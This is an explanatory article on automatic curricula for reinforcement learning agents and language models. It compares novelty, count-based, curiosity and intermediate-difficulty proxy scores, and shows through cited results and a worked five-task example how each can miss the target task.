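# Automatic curricula for reinforcement learning agents, and how novelty, difficulty and compression scores can miss the target task

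## What an automatic curriculum is and why it needs a proxy

An automatic curriculum is an algorithm that chooses or invents the tasks on which a reinforcement learning agent trains, and revises its choice as the agent improves. The idea comes from ordinary teaching. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) uses Quick Chess as its motivating example. This children's game starts on a five-by-five board with only pawns, then adds the king, then other pieces and bigger boards, and ends with full chess. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) traces the use of this idea in machine learning back to 1985, when Selfridge and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart by starting with long, light poles and gradually moving to shorter, heavier ones. People designed both of those sequences,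 whereas an automatic curriculum leaves the design to an algorithm, usually during training.

The target task is the task on which people judge the trained agent. If they judge it on a mix of tasks, that mix is the target distribution. Every other task in the curriculum is meant to prepare the agent for the target. But measuring progress on the target takes a lot of resources, and early in training there is often no progress to measure, so most automatic curricula follow a proxy score, a quantity that stands in for that progress.

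### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), its only guide is evaluative feedback from the environment, so it is never told which action is right. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. A task consists of an environment, its reward function and its starting states.

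In many tasks the reward is sparse. A robot sent to fetch a drink might earn one point only when it hands over the drink. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that all failed attempts then have the same return. Before its first success, the agent therefore cannot tell a near miss from aimless wandering. It seldom reaches that first success by chance. With four possible actions at each step and a single correct path of ten steps, random choice finds the path about once in a million attempts; at twenty steps it is about once in a trillion. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the agent may settle into familiar behaviour that never earns a reward.

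Language models run into the same wall. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In one common family of methods, which includes an algorithm called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and the update makes an attempt more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero and the problem contributes nothing. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability of this. For a problem that the model solves with success rate p, and a group of G attempts, it is

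p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With eight attempts per group, a problem that the model solves half the time wastes fewer than 1% of its groups. A problem that it solves once in a hundred tries wastes about 92%, and one that it never or always solves wastes all of them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, as with GRPO, a problem with no correct attempts gives no gradient under two other standard methods, REINFORCE and RLOO, or under the new method the paper proposes.

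*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from such training runs, describes one where this happened. The reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model and every attempt failed. There was no bug, but the run used compute while the model had no way to learn. The suggested remedies include an easier task, a curriculum, and a check before launch that attempts at the same problem do not all get the same score.

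A better learning algorithm may not remove the need for easier tasks. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked for the path from the centre to a named leaf. The model never succeeded at the start. Plain reinforcement learning didn't help, and neither did three published methods meant for scarce reward, two that assign credit to individual steps and one that encourages varied attempts. All four worked on a smaller graph that the model could already solve about 20% of the time. When Prakash and Buvanesh changed only the training tasks, mixing in an equal share of graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned the hard graphs with plain reinforcement learning. They tested one model on one synthetic puzzle, and they leave open how far the result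 carries over to mathematics or programming.

### The loop between teacher and student

The usual description of an automatic curriculum has two parts, a teacher that selects or generates training tasks and a student that learns to solve them. Papers on language models often call them the proposer (or challenger) and the solver. The set of tasks that the teacher can choose from or generate is the task space, and one task in it often goes by the name of a level. The loop runs like this:

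1. The teacher picks a task, or a set of probabilities over tasks.
2. The student trains on it for a while.
3. The teacher reads a score, for instance the student's return on its latest attempts.
4. The teacher updates its estimate of what each task is worth, and picks again.

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) treats the teacher, like the student, as a decision-maker. The state is the student's whole network, which the teacher cannot observe. The teacher's action is the choice of task, its observation is the student's score, and its reward is the change in that score since the student last trained on the same task. *GACL* (2025), a method for robots, has the same structure, but its teacher's state is the full history of tasks set and scores earned.

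Matiisen and colleagues tested their automatic teacher in the video game Minecraft, on mazes whose rooms are separated by walls and lava. The five tasks ranged from a single room to four rooms in a row, which was the target. An agent trained only on the target maze made no progress, and an agent trained on a uniform mix of all five tasks progressed slowly. A hand-tuned sequence brought the agent to an acceptable level, and the automatic teacher did about as well. Each average comes from three runs, so small differences between the methods mean little.

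That uniform mix is the field's standard baseline. Uniform sampling, which roboticists call domain randomisation, draws training tasks at random, with no adaptive teacher. It needs no score, adds no computation, and gives every useful task some share of the practice. It can also be hard to beat. Matiisen and colleagues found it surprisingly efficient in a second experiment, on adding numbers of varying lengths. But the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from less experience and generalised better with two methods of filtering and replaying levels than with uniform sampling.

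The comparison also depends on how much of the work is counted. Narvekar and colleagues distinguish between counting only the training on the target task, adding the practice on intermediate tasks, and also adding the work of constructing the curriculum. A method that is far ahead when only target-task training is counted can fall behind when all the work is included.

### The aim, and why teachers seldom optimise it

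Portelas and colleagues state the aim formally. Let D be the rule that maps the history of training to the next task, and let P(T, N) be the student's performance on task T after N training steps. The aim is to find the D that maximises

∫ P(T, N) dT, with T drawn from the target distribution.

The training tasks do not appear in this expression and matter only through their effect on the student by step N. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) writes the same aim as a weighted sum over tasks, which covers the case of a single target by giving that task all the weight.

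One reason the teacher may be unable to maximise performance on the target task directly is that a student who never succeeds at the task gives the teacher no feedback. Matiisen and colleagues call performance on the final task the obvious criterion, but reject it for this reason. They instead add up performance on all the tasks, assuming that the final task contains the elements of the earlier ones. Pappalardo and colleagues tested training on the target alone in Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting, with 256 goals. They designated four of these goals as targets in turn, and the student ended with zero success on all four, even after spending the entire training budget of about 1.5 billion steps on the target. Under a curriculum that favoured tasks with a predicted benefit for the target, the same learner finished with a success rate of 79% on one of the four, placing a furnace,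 and 44% on another, reaching the dungeon.

Measuring how well a curriculum works also requires training a student on all of it. Ten tasks and five slots already make 100,000 possible sequences, each of which would need its own training run, and probably several, since results vary from run to run. Narvekar and Stone (2018) showed in *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that a teacher can learn from repeated runs. The teacher's state was the student's current knowledge, and its reward was the negative of the time each task took to learn. On a grid of keys and locks and on the game Ms. Pac-Man, the teacher's curricula eventually got students to the target faster than direct training did. But each episode of the teacher's learning was a complete curriculum for a student, and according to the paper, training the teacher can take significantly more experience than learning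 the target from scratch. Building a curriculum within a single run can still require a lot of extra training. *Autonomous Curriculum Design via Relative Entropy Based Task Modifications* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm that needs the student to train on the target and on every candidate task at every step of the curriculum.

Practising one task may also bring benefits on other tasks, or later. Pappalardo and colleagues split the value of one unit of practice on a task into the improvement on that task, the immediate improvement (or damage) on other tasks, and the change in what the student can learn afterwards, all weighted by importance to the target. A score taken from the practised task measures only the first part. The paper also gives three conditions that together make it right to pick whichever task improves most from its own practice: all tasks matter equally, practice on one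 does not affect performance on the others, and practice now does not affect the gains available later. The last two conditions exclude transfer between tasks, which is the main reason to have a curriculum, and the first fails when there is a single target.

Automatic curricula therefore use proxies, which most methods compute from data that the training run already produces. These proxies measure how new a situation is to the student, how badly the student predicts it, how close a task is to intermediate difficulty, or how fast the student's performance on it is changing.

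### What the teacher controls

Curriculum methods also differ in what they let the teacher do. In the simplest, the teacher works from a fixed pool of tasks, such as the five mazes or the 256 Craftax goals. People choose the tasks in advance, and the teacher only decides how much the student practices each one. If the pool has no tasks between the student's current ability and the target, the teacher cannot add them, whatever score it uses.

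Other teachers set the parameters of a generator, a program that builds a level from a few numbers. These might be the board size and number of pawns in Quick Chess, or the height and spacing of obstacles in a walking simulator. The task space can then be continuous and very large. Parts of it may be unsolvable, and Narvekar and colleagues note that some of these methods still need a human designer to check that the tasks have solutions. There are also mixed designs, such as a form of Prioritized Level Replay described in the survey of meta-learning. It sometimes draws a new level at random and otherwise replays stored levels with high estimated regret (the best achievable return minus the student's return).

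A teacher can also write new tasks. PowerPlay, which Schmidhuber introduced in 2013, searches simultaneously for a new problem and a modified solver that can handle it and all the earlier ones. A limited computing budget steers the search towards the simplest problem that the old solver could not solve. PowerPlay has no target task and can go on indefinitely. In more recent work, language models write problems for themselves and the checkers for the answers, so errors in a checker produce incorrect rewards.

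The last kind doesn't need a separate teacher. It leaves the task unchanged and adds a bonus to the reward. This intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own experience, such as how rarely it has visited a state. Portelas and colleagues count this as a curriculum because the bonus changes as the agent explores and different regions are unfamiliar.

### Five tasks and three ways to fail

A small invented example helps compare the scores. Suppose a student can practise any of five tasks for one block of training, starting from the same point each time, and its success rates change as follows.

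| Task | Success before | Success after | Change in target success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| Impossible | 0.00 | 0.00 | none |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| Unrelated skill | 0.50 | 0.70 | none |
| Stepping stone | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.05 |

In the coin-flip task, the student guesses the outcome of a fair toss, so success is pure luck and practice cannot improve it. The unrelated skill is a real skill, but the target task does not use it. A stepping stone is another task that makes the target easier to learn, and it is the only one of the five worth practising here.

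The right-hand column determines which task to choose, but a teacher normally doesn't have it. To fill it in, the teacher would have to train five copies of the student, one per task, and test each on the target. Even then, it might miss an improvement. If the success rate on the target rose from zero to 0.05, twenty test attempts would all fail more than a third of the time.

Without that column, a proxy can favour tasks the student cannot learn, tasks it has already mastered, or tasks that it can learn but that don't help with the target. A teacher that looks for the hardest task picks the impossible one. A teacher that prefers success rates near one half favours the coin flip, which ties for first with the unrelated skill before practice and ranks first alone afterwards. A teacher that maximises raw reward picks the mastered task, which is why, according to Portelas and colleagues, curricula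 that gather new experience do not simply maximise reward. A teacher that looks for the largest improvement avoids all three tasks but still picks the wrong one, because the unrelated skill gains 0.20 and the stepping stone only 0.15.

Tasks that the student can learn but that don't help with the target are the hardest to spot, because the student's scores do go up. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025) describes task generators that produce misaligned source tasks, on which the agent trains without ever mastering the target, and uses knowledge of cause and effect in the environment to filter them out. Prakash and Buvanesh saw the same problem with their star graphs. Besides the helpful graphs, they tried two easier sets, one with two branches of five nodes and one with five branches of two nodes, each mixed in equal parts with the hard graphs. In both cases the reward rose to about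 0.5 and stopped, because the model had learned the easy half and none of the hard half. On the two-branch graphs it had learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, and on the short ones it looked up the next node in a list. Neither habit helps on the hard graphs, which have ten long branches. When they mixed all the sets in equal proportions, without deciding which was useful, the model learned the hard graphs.

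## The case for novelty and curiosity

A student that never reaches the reward gets no guidance from it, but its training algorithm can still measure whether a situation is new. People who favour novelty as a proxy think this is enough to make progress. If reward is rare, it probably lies somewhere the student has not yet been, so a student that keeps reaching new situations should find it sooner than one that moves at random. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) adds that a curious agent learns skills that may help it earn rewards later. Using novelty also spares the designer the difficult job of working out which intermediate steps lead to the target.

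### Searching without an objective

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, take this argument furthest. They work with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate controllers, change them at random and breed from the best, usually those closest to the objective. They object that selecting for closeness often fails to reward the intermediate steps needed to reach the objective. Their example is a Chinese finger trap. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, which seems to trap them more tightly, so a score for pulling them apart would penalise the correct first move. They call such an objective deceptive. A designer can get around deception with a hand-made series of easier tasks, but this requires close knowledge of the problem, and for an ambitious goal the right steps may be impossible to identify in advance.

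Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective. The algorithm records how each candidate behaves, for instance where a robot ends up in a maze, and favours candidates that behave unlike earlier ones. *NOVELEAT*, a paper that combines novelty search with an objective, gives the score as the average distance to the k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k,

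where x is the new behaviour and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour in an archive of earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley expect complexity to grow as a by-product, because there are only so many simple behaviours and the search eventually runs out of them.

In Lehman and Stanley's deceptive maze, novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer evaluations than a search guided by the objective. In a simulation of two-legged walking, it produced controllers that walked significantly further. Lehman and Stanley say the method is no panacea. A person must also still decide how to measure the distance between two behaviours. In a maze, the end position is a natural choice because the goal is itself a position, but other tasks may not offer such a helpful measure.

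### Counting visits

In reinforcement learning, methods that seek novelty usually keep the task's reward and add an intrinsic reward to it. The total at step t is e_t + i_t, where e_t comes from the environment and i_t is the bonus. The simplest bonus counts visits. If the agent has been in a state n times, it receives

i = β / √n,

where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 at a count of one, 0.1 at a hundred and 0.01 at ten thousand. As the agent keeps returning to one room, the bonus there fades, and the less familiar states beyond it become more attractive.

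The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of n noisy observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It is therefore largest where the agent knows least about the rewards and the effects of its actions. According to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016), a 2008 algorithm with this bonus guarantees a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. The paper also cites a proof that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/n produces too little exploration for such a guarantee.

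These guarantees apply to problems with a manageable list of states. In a video game, the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so almost every count is zero or one and everything looks new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model. A density model assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability that it gives to screen x, and ρ′ the probability that it would give to x after seeing it once more. If the model were simply counting, a pseudo-count N̂ out of a total n̂ would satisfy

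ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1).

Solving these equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is about 9. If the probability rises only to 0.101, the pseudo-count is about 90, because the model had little left to learn about that screen. A screen that has never appeared can still have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles earlier ones.

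The best-known test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with 24 rooms of traps on its first level and very few rewards. Most published agents had scored close to zero on it. With a pseudo-count bonus, an agent learned to navigate 15 of the rooms consistently within 50 million frames. The bonus also led to quick progress in *Venture*, another of the five hard games tested.

### Curiosity as prediction error

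A second family of methods measures how badly the agent predicts what will happen next. A forward model takes the current state and the chosen action and predicts the next state. Its error tends to be high in unfamiliar places and to fall as the model trains on them. Pathak and colleagues use this intrinsic reward:

i_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖².

Here φ turns an image into a list of numbers called features, φ̂ is the forward model's prediction of those features, and η sets the scale.

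The choice of features φ determines what the agent is curious about. If the model predicts raw pixels, leaves moving in a breeze keep its error high indefinitely, although they don't affect the agent. Pathak and colleagues therefore learn the features by training a network on inverse dynamics, which means predicting the action the agent took between two successive states. The leaves don't help predict the action, so training doesn't push the features to encode them.

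Pathak and colleagues tested curiosity rewards in a nine-room 3D maze built in the game *Doom*, where the only external reward was for finding a vest. When agents started at the farthest point, about 350 well-chosen steps from the vest, those with no curiosity reward never succeeded, and neither did those with a curiosity reward based on pixels. Agents with a curiosity reward based on inverse-dynamics features achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, although the plots show only three runs per method. On an easier version of the maze, the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers and none of the agents found the vest, so the benefit did not come simply from adding an unpredictable reward.

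*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compares four kinds of features by three properties. Features are stable if they stay the same during training, compact if they are few and leave out irrelevant detail, and sufficient if they keep everything important.

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | yes | no | yes |
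| Random network | yes | maybe | maybe |
| Inverse dynamics | no | yes | maybe |
| Autoencoder (learns to compress and rebuild images) | no | yes | yes |

Pixels worked badly in every environment. Random features, from a network that nobody trains, did surprisingly well, probably because they never change and so give the forward model a fixed target. Inverse-dynamics features appeared to transfer better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

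### Fifty-four environments without a reward

The same study contains the strongest evidence for curiosity. Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone, without the game's score, in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated-robot tasks, two-player Pong and two mazes. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because it can give away the task. In *Breakout*, for example, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of one point for every step alive is enough to produce a high score.

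The inverse-dynamics agent still collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and the random-features agent did so in 70%. The appendix puts these figures at about 71% and 67% for most of training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

In *Breakout*, each hit removes a brick and makes the remaining pattern harder to predict, so a curious agent collects points as a by-product. Losing all its lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it also learns to stay alive.

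A random agent is a weak baseline, and Burda and colleagues' explanation of the result limits how far it generalises. Game designers already build curricula by placing new scenery, enemies and abilities along the route they want players to follow, so an agent that looks for novelty tends to follow that route as well. A curious agent can still do worse than a random one, as in *Atlantis* and *IceHockey*, where Burda and colleagues suggest that the reward has little to do with exploration or that the agent explores inefficiently. In the ordinary version of Pong, the agent's rallies grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was learning to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win points.

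Curiosity is easier to justify as an addition to a sparse reward than as a replacement for it. In a nine-room maze with a single reward at the far end, the agent without curiosity did not find the goal in any trial, while agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

### Random network distillation

Forward models have a weakness known as the noisy TV: an outcome that is truly random, like static on a screen, stays surprising however often the agent sees it. Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a prediction problem without any randomness in its answers. A target network f, with random weights that never change, turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ trains to reproduce that output on the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is its remaining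 error:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The target network's outputs have no meaning in themselves, but the predictor usually makes smaller errors on observations that resemble its training data, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an observation is. Burda and colleagues list four possible causes of prediction error: too little similar data, a random answer, a model that cannot represent the answer, and a training process that fails to find it. Only the first indicates novelty. Using a fixed target network of the same type as the predictor removes the second and third causes, but training can still fail to find the answer.

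The method averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. It also raised the average on *Venture* from zero to 1,859. The results on the other four hard games were weaker. Neither agent found any positive reward on *Pitfall!*, and their scores were close on *Solaris* and *Gravitar*. The bonus raised the score on *Private Eye* from 105 to 8,666, still far below the human average of 69,571.

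Burda and colleagues describe the short-lived bonuses as stepping stones to nearby new states, but acknowledge their limits. The last room of the first level in *Montezuma's Revenge* lies behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, which means giving up the immediate reward for opening them. Saving a key isn't novel enough to make up for that loss, and the agent rarely found this strategy. The method works well for deciding whether to try an object in front of the agent, but not for plans whose reward comes much later.

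### Novelty of whole levels

The teachers discussed so far are bonuses within a single environment. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) uses novelty to choose training levels. In unsupervised environment design, a teacher generates levels for a student who is finally tested on unseen levels. The teacher usually scores levels by regret, but Teoh and colleagues object that this does not guarantee varied experience. If the student cannot reduce its regret on some levels, for instance because it cannot see enough of its surroundings, the teacher may keep choosing those levels after the student has stopped learning.

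Earlier methods measured the novelty of a level from its settings, such as the height of obstacles. But very different settings can produce much the same experience, and the same settings can produce different levels. The method of Teoh and colleagues, CENIE, instead looks at what the student goes through:

1. The teacher stores the student's recent state-action pairs, each consisting of a situation and what the student did in it.
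2. It fits a density model, a weighted mix of bell curves, to those pairs.
3. The student tries a new level, which produces a set X of new pairs.
4. The level's novelty is −(1/|X|) Σ log p(x), the average improbability of those pairs under the density model.

A level therefore scores highly if it takes the student into situations, or draws actions from it, that have been rare in its recent training. The teacher ranks the stored levels by novelty and by regret, converts each ranking into probabilities P_N and P_R, and draws levels with probability

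P = αP_N + (1 − α)P_R.

Teoh and colleagues added CENIE to two regret-based methods: a version of Prioritized Level Replay, and ACCEL, which makes new levels by editing old ones. In maze tasks, adding CENIE improved Prioritized Level Replay's results in seven of eight test environments. On a maze much larger than any in training, its success rate rose from less than 10% to close to 50%. ACCEL succeeded about as often on that maze with CENIE as without it.

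Teoh and colleagues tested students in a racing simulator on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. The average return was 214 with uniform sampling, 392 with regret, 465 with novelty alone and 553 with both. Novelty alone was less useful in a walking simulator, where it matched regret in Prioritized Level Replay and did worse than regret in ACCEL. Teoh and colleagues suggest that exploration mattered less there because the student received frequent rewards.

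In the walking results, wider coverage also did not guarantee a better student. CENIE raised the share of the mapped state-action space that students visited from 43.4% to 55.3% with Prioritized Level Replay, and from 42.5% to 47.6% with ACCEL. The ACCEL students covered less but transferred better to new terrain, probably because ACCEL starts with easy levels and makes them harder through small edits. Coverage is also a more natural proxy here than it would be for a single target, since students are tested on varied, unfamiliar levels.

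### Exploration bonuses in 2025 and 2026

The Atari results are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use and revise the methods behind them. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) calls random network distillation a prominent algorithm. It also points out that its bonus is not a visit count, and that how quickly the bonus fades can't be predicted because it depends on how the network trains.

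Much of the recent work concerns language models, which also rarely receive reward when they train on hard problems. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for uncertainty about the next word, for unfamiliar attempts as measured by random network distillation, and for answers whose meaning or internal representation differs from the others. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's own internal representations instead of older methods, which are hard to apply to language models. Counts do not suit such large spaces of possible answers, and curiosity models and random network distillation need extra networks, which add a lot of complexity at this scale.

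If an algorithm counts strings of text, it keeps separate counts for two solutions that differ only in wording. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, studied this in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and extends the branches with the best combination of estimated value and exploration bonus. In one of their trees, the search had tried one line of reasoning eight times, but a reworded copy had a count of one, the same as a different idea. They prove that in a simplified setting, if every inferior option comes in m equivalent versions, a search with separate counts eventually loses m times as much reward as one with a shared count.

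A coin-flipping network, a method from 2023, can estimate a novelty bonus of 1/√n for an internal representation that has occurred n times. At each occurrence, the network is trained to predict a fresh list of random labels, each +1 or −1. Because the labels are random, the best prediction is the average of the labels already paired with that representation. After one visit, each average is +1 or −1. After n visits, the positive and negative labels mostly cancel, and the expected square of each average is 1/n, whose square root is the bonus. Similar representations share their visit history because the network gives them similar outputs.

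Zhang and colleagues replaced ordinary counts with these learned counts during both training and answering. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.96 percentage points for one model and 4.37 for another, compared with standard tree search. Standard tree search already has an exploration bonus, so the gain is evidence that the learned counts work better than ordinary ones. *Count Counts* (2025) uses the same kind of network without tree search and adds the resulting bonus to the reward during GRPO training.

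*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers that the model itself finds surprising. Its bonus B is the negative average log-probability of the words in the answer, and the total reward is

r + min(αB, |r|/κ),

where r is the reward for the task, α scales the bonus and κ limits its size. The cap stops curiosity from outweighing the task. But if a wrong answer earns zero, the cap is also zero, so the bonus can only favour some correct answers over others. It can keep a model's successful solutions varied, but it cannot help with a problem that the model never solves, which was the original reason for seeking novelty.

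### The five tasks scored by counts

Suppose the teacher scores each of the five tasks by 1/√n, where n is the number of times the student from the earlier example has seen it, as listed below. The coin-flip task shows a new random image each time, so the count for its current image is always 1.

| Task | Count | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Impossible | 400 | 0.05 |
| Coin flip | 1 | 1.00 |
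| Unrelated skill | 400 | 0.05 |
| Stepping stone | 2,500 | 0.02 |

The coin flip has the highest bonus by a factor of 20, and it will stay highest because its bonus never falls. If the teacher counted visits to the task instead of to each image, the coin flip's bonus would eventually fall. But the teacher would still choose the impossible task and the unrelated skill over the stepping stone until it had visited each of them another 2,100 times. Once the counts were level, it would take the tasks in turn. On a fixed list of tasks, a count bonus therefore eventually spreads practice evenly, much as uniform sampling does.

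Counting is more useful when success in one place gives access to another. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, opening a door leads to rooms with low counts, so the bonus rewards the agent for getting further into the game. Success at one of the five tasks doesn't give access to another, and the counts contain no information about which task helps with the target.

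## The case for tasks of intermediate difficulty

People who favour difficulty as a proxy look at how well the student does on a task, which a visit count doesn't measure. A student learns nothing from a task it always fails, because no attempt is better than the rest, or from one it always solves, because it has no room to improve. The teacher should therefore choose tasks that the student solves some of the time, and replace them with harder ones as it improves. Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trace the idea to educational psychology, where the "zone of proximal development" means the tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for a learner.

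*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) adds that an agent stops learning once it has mastered a fixed set of environments. Random sampling from a larger space doesn't solve this, Jiang argues, because the more ways there are to build an environment, the less likely a random draw is to be useful. A teacher that keeps choosing tasks at the edge of the student's ability could avoid both problems if the task space is rich enough.

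### Why the training signal vanishes

The argument is easiest to check in GRPO's comparison of attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes n attempts, of which s are correct, and each earns a reward r of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The average reward is μ = s/n, and attempt i gets an advantage of

A_i = r_i − μ.

The update is the sum of A_i ∇ log π(y_i) over all the attempts, where π(y_i) is the probability the model gives attempt y_i, and ∇ log π(y_i) is the direction of change in the model that increases this probability fastest. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If none or all eight are correct, every advantage is zero, and so is the update. GRPO normally also divides the advantages by a positive measure of how much the rewards vary, which leaves zero advantages at zero.

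When s of the n attempts in a group are correct, the average squared advantage is (s/n)(1 − s/n). It is largest when half the attempts are correct, and about 0.19 when two out of eight are.

Larger groups cannot help a model whose success rate p on a problem is exactly zero. The expected reward on that problem equals p, which has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The gradient is zero at both limits, so gradient ascent on the expected reward does not change the model there.

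### Where p(1 − p) comes from

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the student solves a task. It is zero when the student always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the student succeeds half the time. There are three ways to derive this formula.

Tzannetos and colleagues start with the product of two quantities, the chance that the student succeeds and the room it has to improve:

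p(p* − p),

where p* is the success rate of the best possible policy, so p* − p is the student's regret. Since the teacher doesn't normally know p*, Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1 for every task, which gives p(1 − p). They warn that this can mislead the teacher if even the best policy often fails.

They also derive the score from a single learning step in a simple setting. Each task offers two actions. The first reaches the goal with probability p*, and the second never does. If the student chooses the first action with probability q, its success rate is p = qp*. The policy stores a separate number for each action in each task, and the learning algorithm, REINFORCE, changes these numbers only after a success. It then raises the first action's number by η(1 − q) and lowers the second's by the same amount, where η is the learning rate. Successes occur with probability p, so the expected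 movement towards the best policy is

p × 2η(1 − q) = 2ηp(1 − p/p*).

When p* is 1 for every task, this is 2ηp(1 − p), and choosing the task with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement from one step. The result depends on there being no transfer between tasks, meaning that practice in one has no effect on any other. The conditions that Pappalardo and colleagues give for picking whichever task improves most also rule out transfer.

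Learnability is also the variance of the student's reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, its square equals itself, so the variance is p − p². Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, use this to study how much a model can gain from one update. For a small step of size β, the gain in expected reward J is about β‖∇J‖². Under an assumption about which quantities are uncorrelated, they prove that for an algorithm using the advantages above

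‖∇J‖² ≤ C × p(1 − p),

where C measures how strongly changes in the model affect the probabilities of its attempts. This is only an upper bound. It implies that a problem with very low learnability can teach the model little in one step, but a problem with high learnability may also teach it little. The abstract that Foster and colleagues published in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings claims more, namely that the theory proves their method maximises expected improvement.

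The bound no longer depends on learnability if the algorithm divides advantages by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. Foster and colleagues reply that several attempts to replicate a well-known training run worked much better without this division. They also measured the correlation between learnability and ‖∇J‖² on two sets of mathematics problems. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.71 across the algorithms they tested, although the lowest value was not statistically significant.

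Tzannetos and colleagues tested whether both factors in the product matter. They compared a teacher that used the full score with an "easy" one that used only p and a "hard" one that used only 1 − p. In one environment a point had to move through a gate, and in the other an agent had to rearrange objects on a grid. The average rewards after a million training steps were as follows.

| Teacher | Point through a gate | Grid puzzles |
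|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Easy, p | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Hard, 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both, p(1 − p) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The version of p(1 − p) in the table uses the student's own prediction of its success, so it needs no extra attempts. Measuring success directly raised the averages to 0.84 and 0.76, but took 17 and 34 times as many environment steps. The lead over uniform sampling on the grid puzzles is small, and results for the gate varied a lot between runs.

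Predicting success has its own difficulty. Suppose a predictor gives a group of problems a success rate of 0.5. They could all be of medium difficulty, or half could be trivial and half impossible. If the true success rates in the group have mean μ and variance τ², their average learnability is

μ(1 − μ) − τ².

This is 0.25 in the first case and zero in the second. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains its predictor on how much the rewards vary within groups of attempts, not on the average success rate.

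### Finding goals at the edge

Knowing the ideal success rate doesn't tell a teacher how to find tasks that have it. Goal GAN, which *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduced, looks for goals that the student reaches with a success rate between two limits, P_min and P_max. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the usual reason: harder goals yield little reward to learn from, and easier ones leave little room for improvement. Goal GAN trains two networks, a generator that produces goals and a discriminator that judges them. According to *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which sets out a version of the algorithm, the main steps are:

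1. The student attempts a set of goals, and the teacher records which attempts succeed.
2. A success predictor labels each goal as inside or outside the two limits.
3. The discriminator learns to tell the two groups apart.
4. The generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator places inside the limits, and these become the next set.

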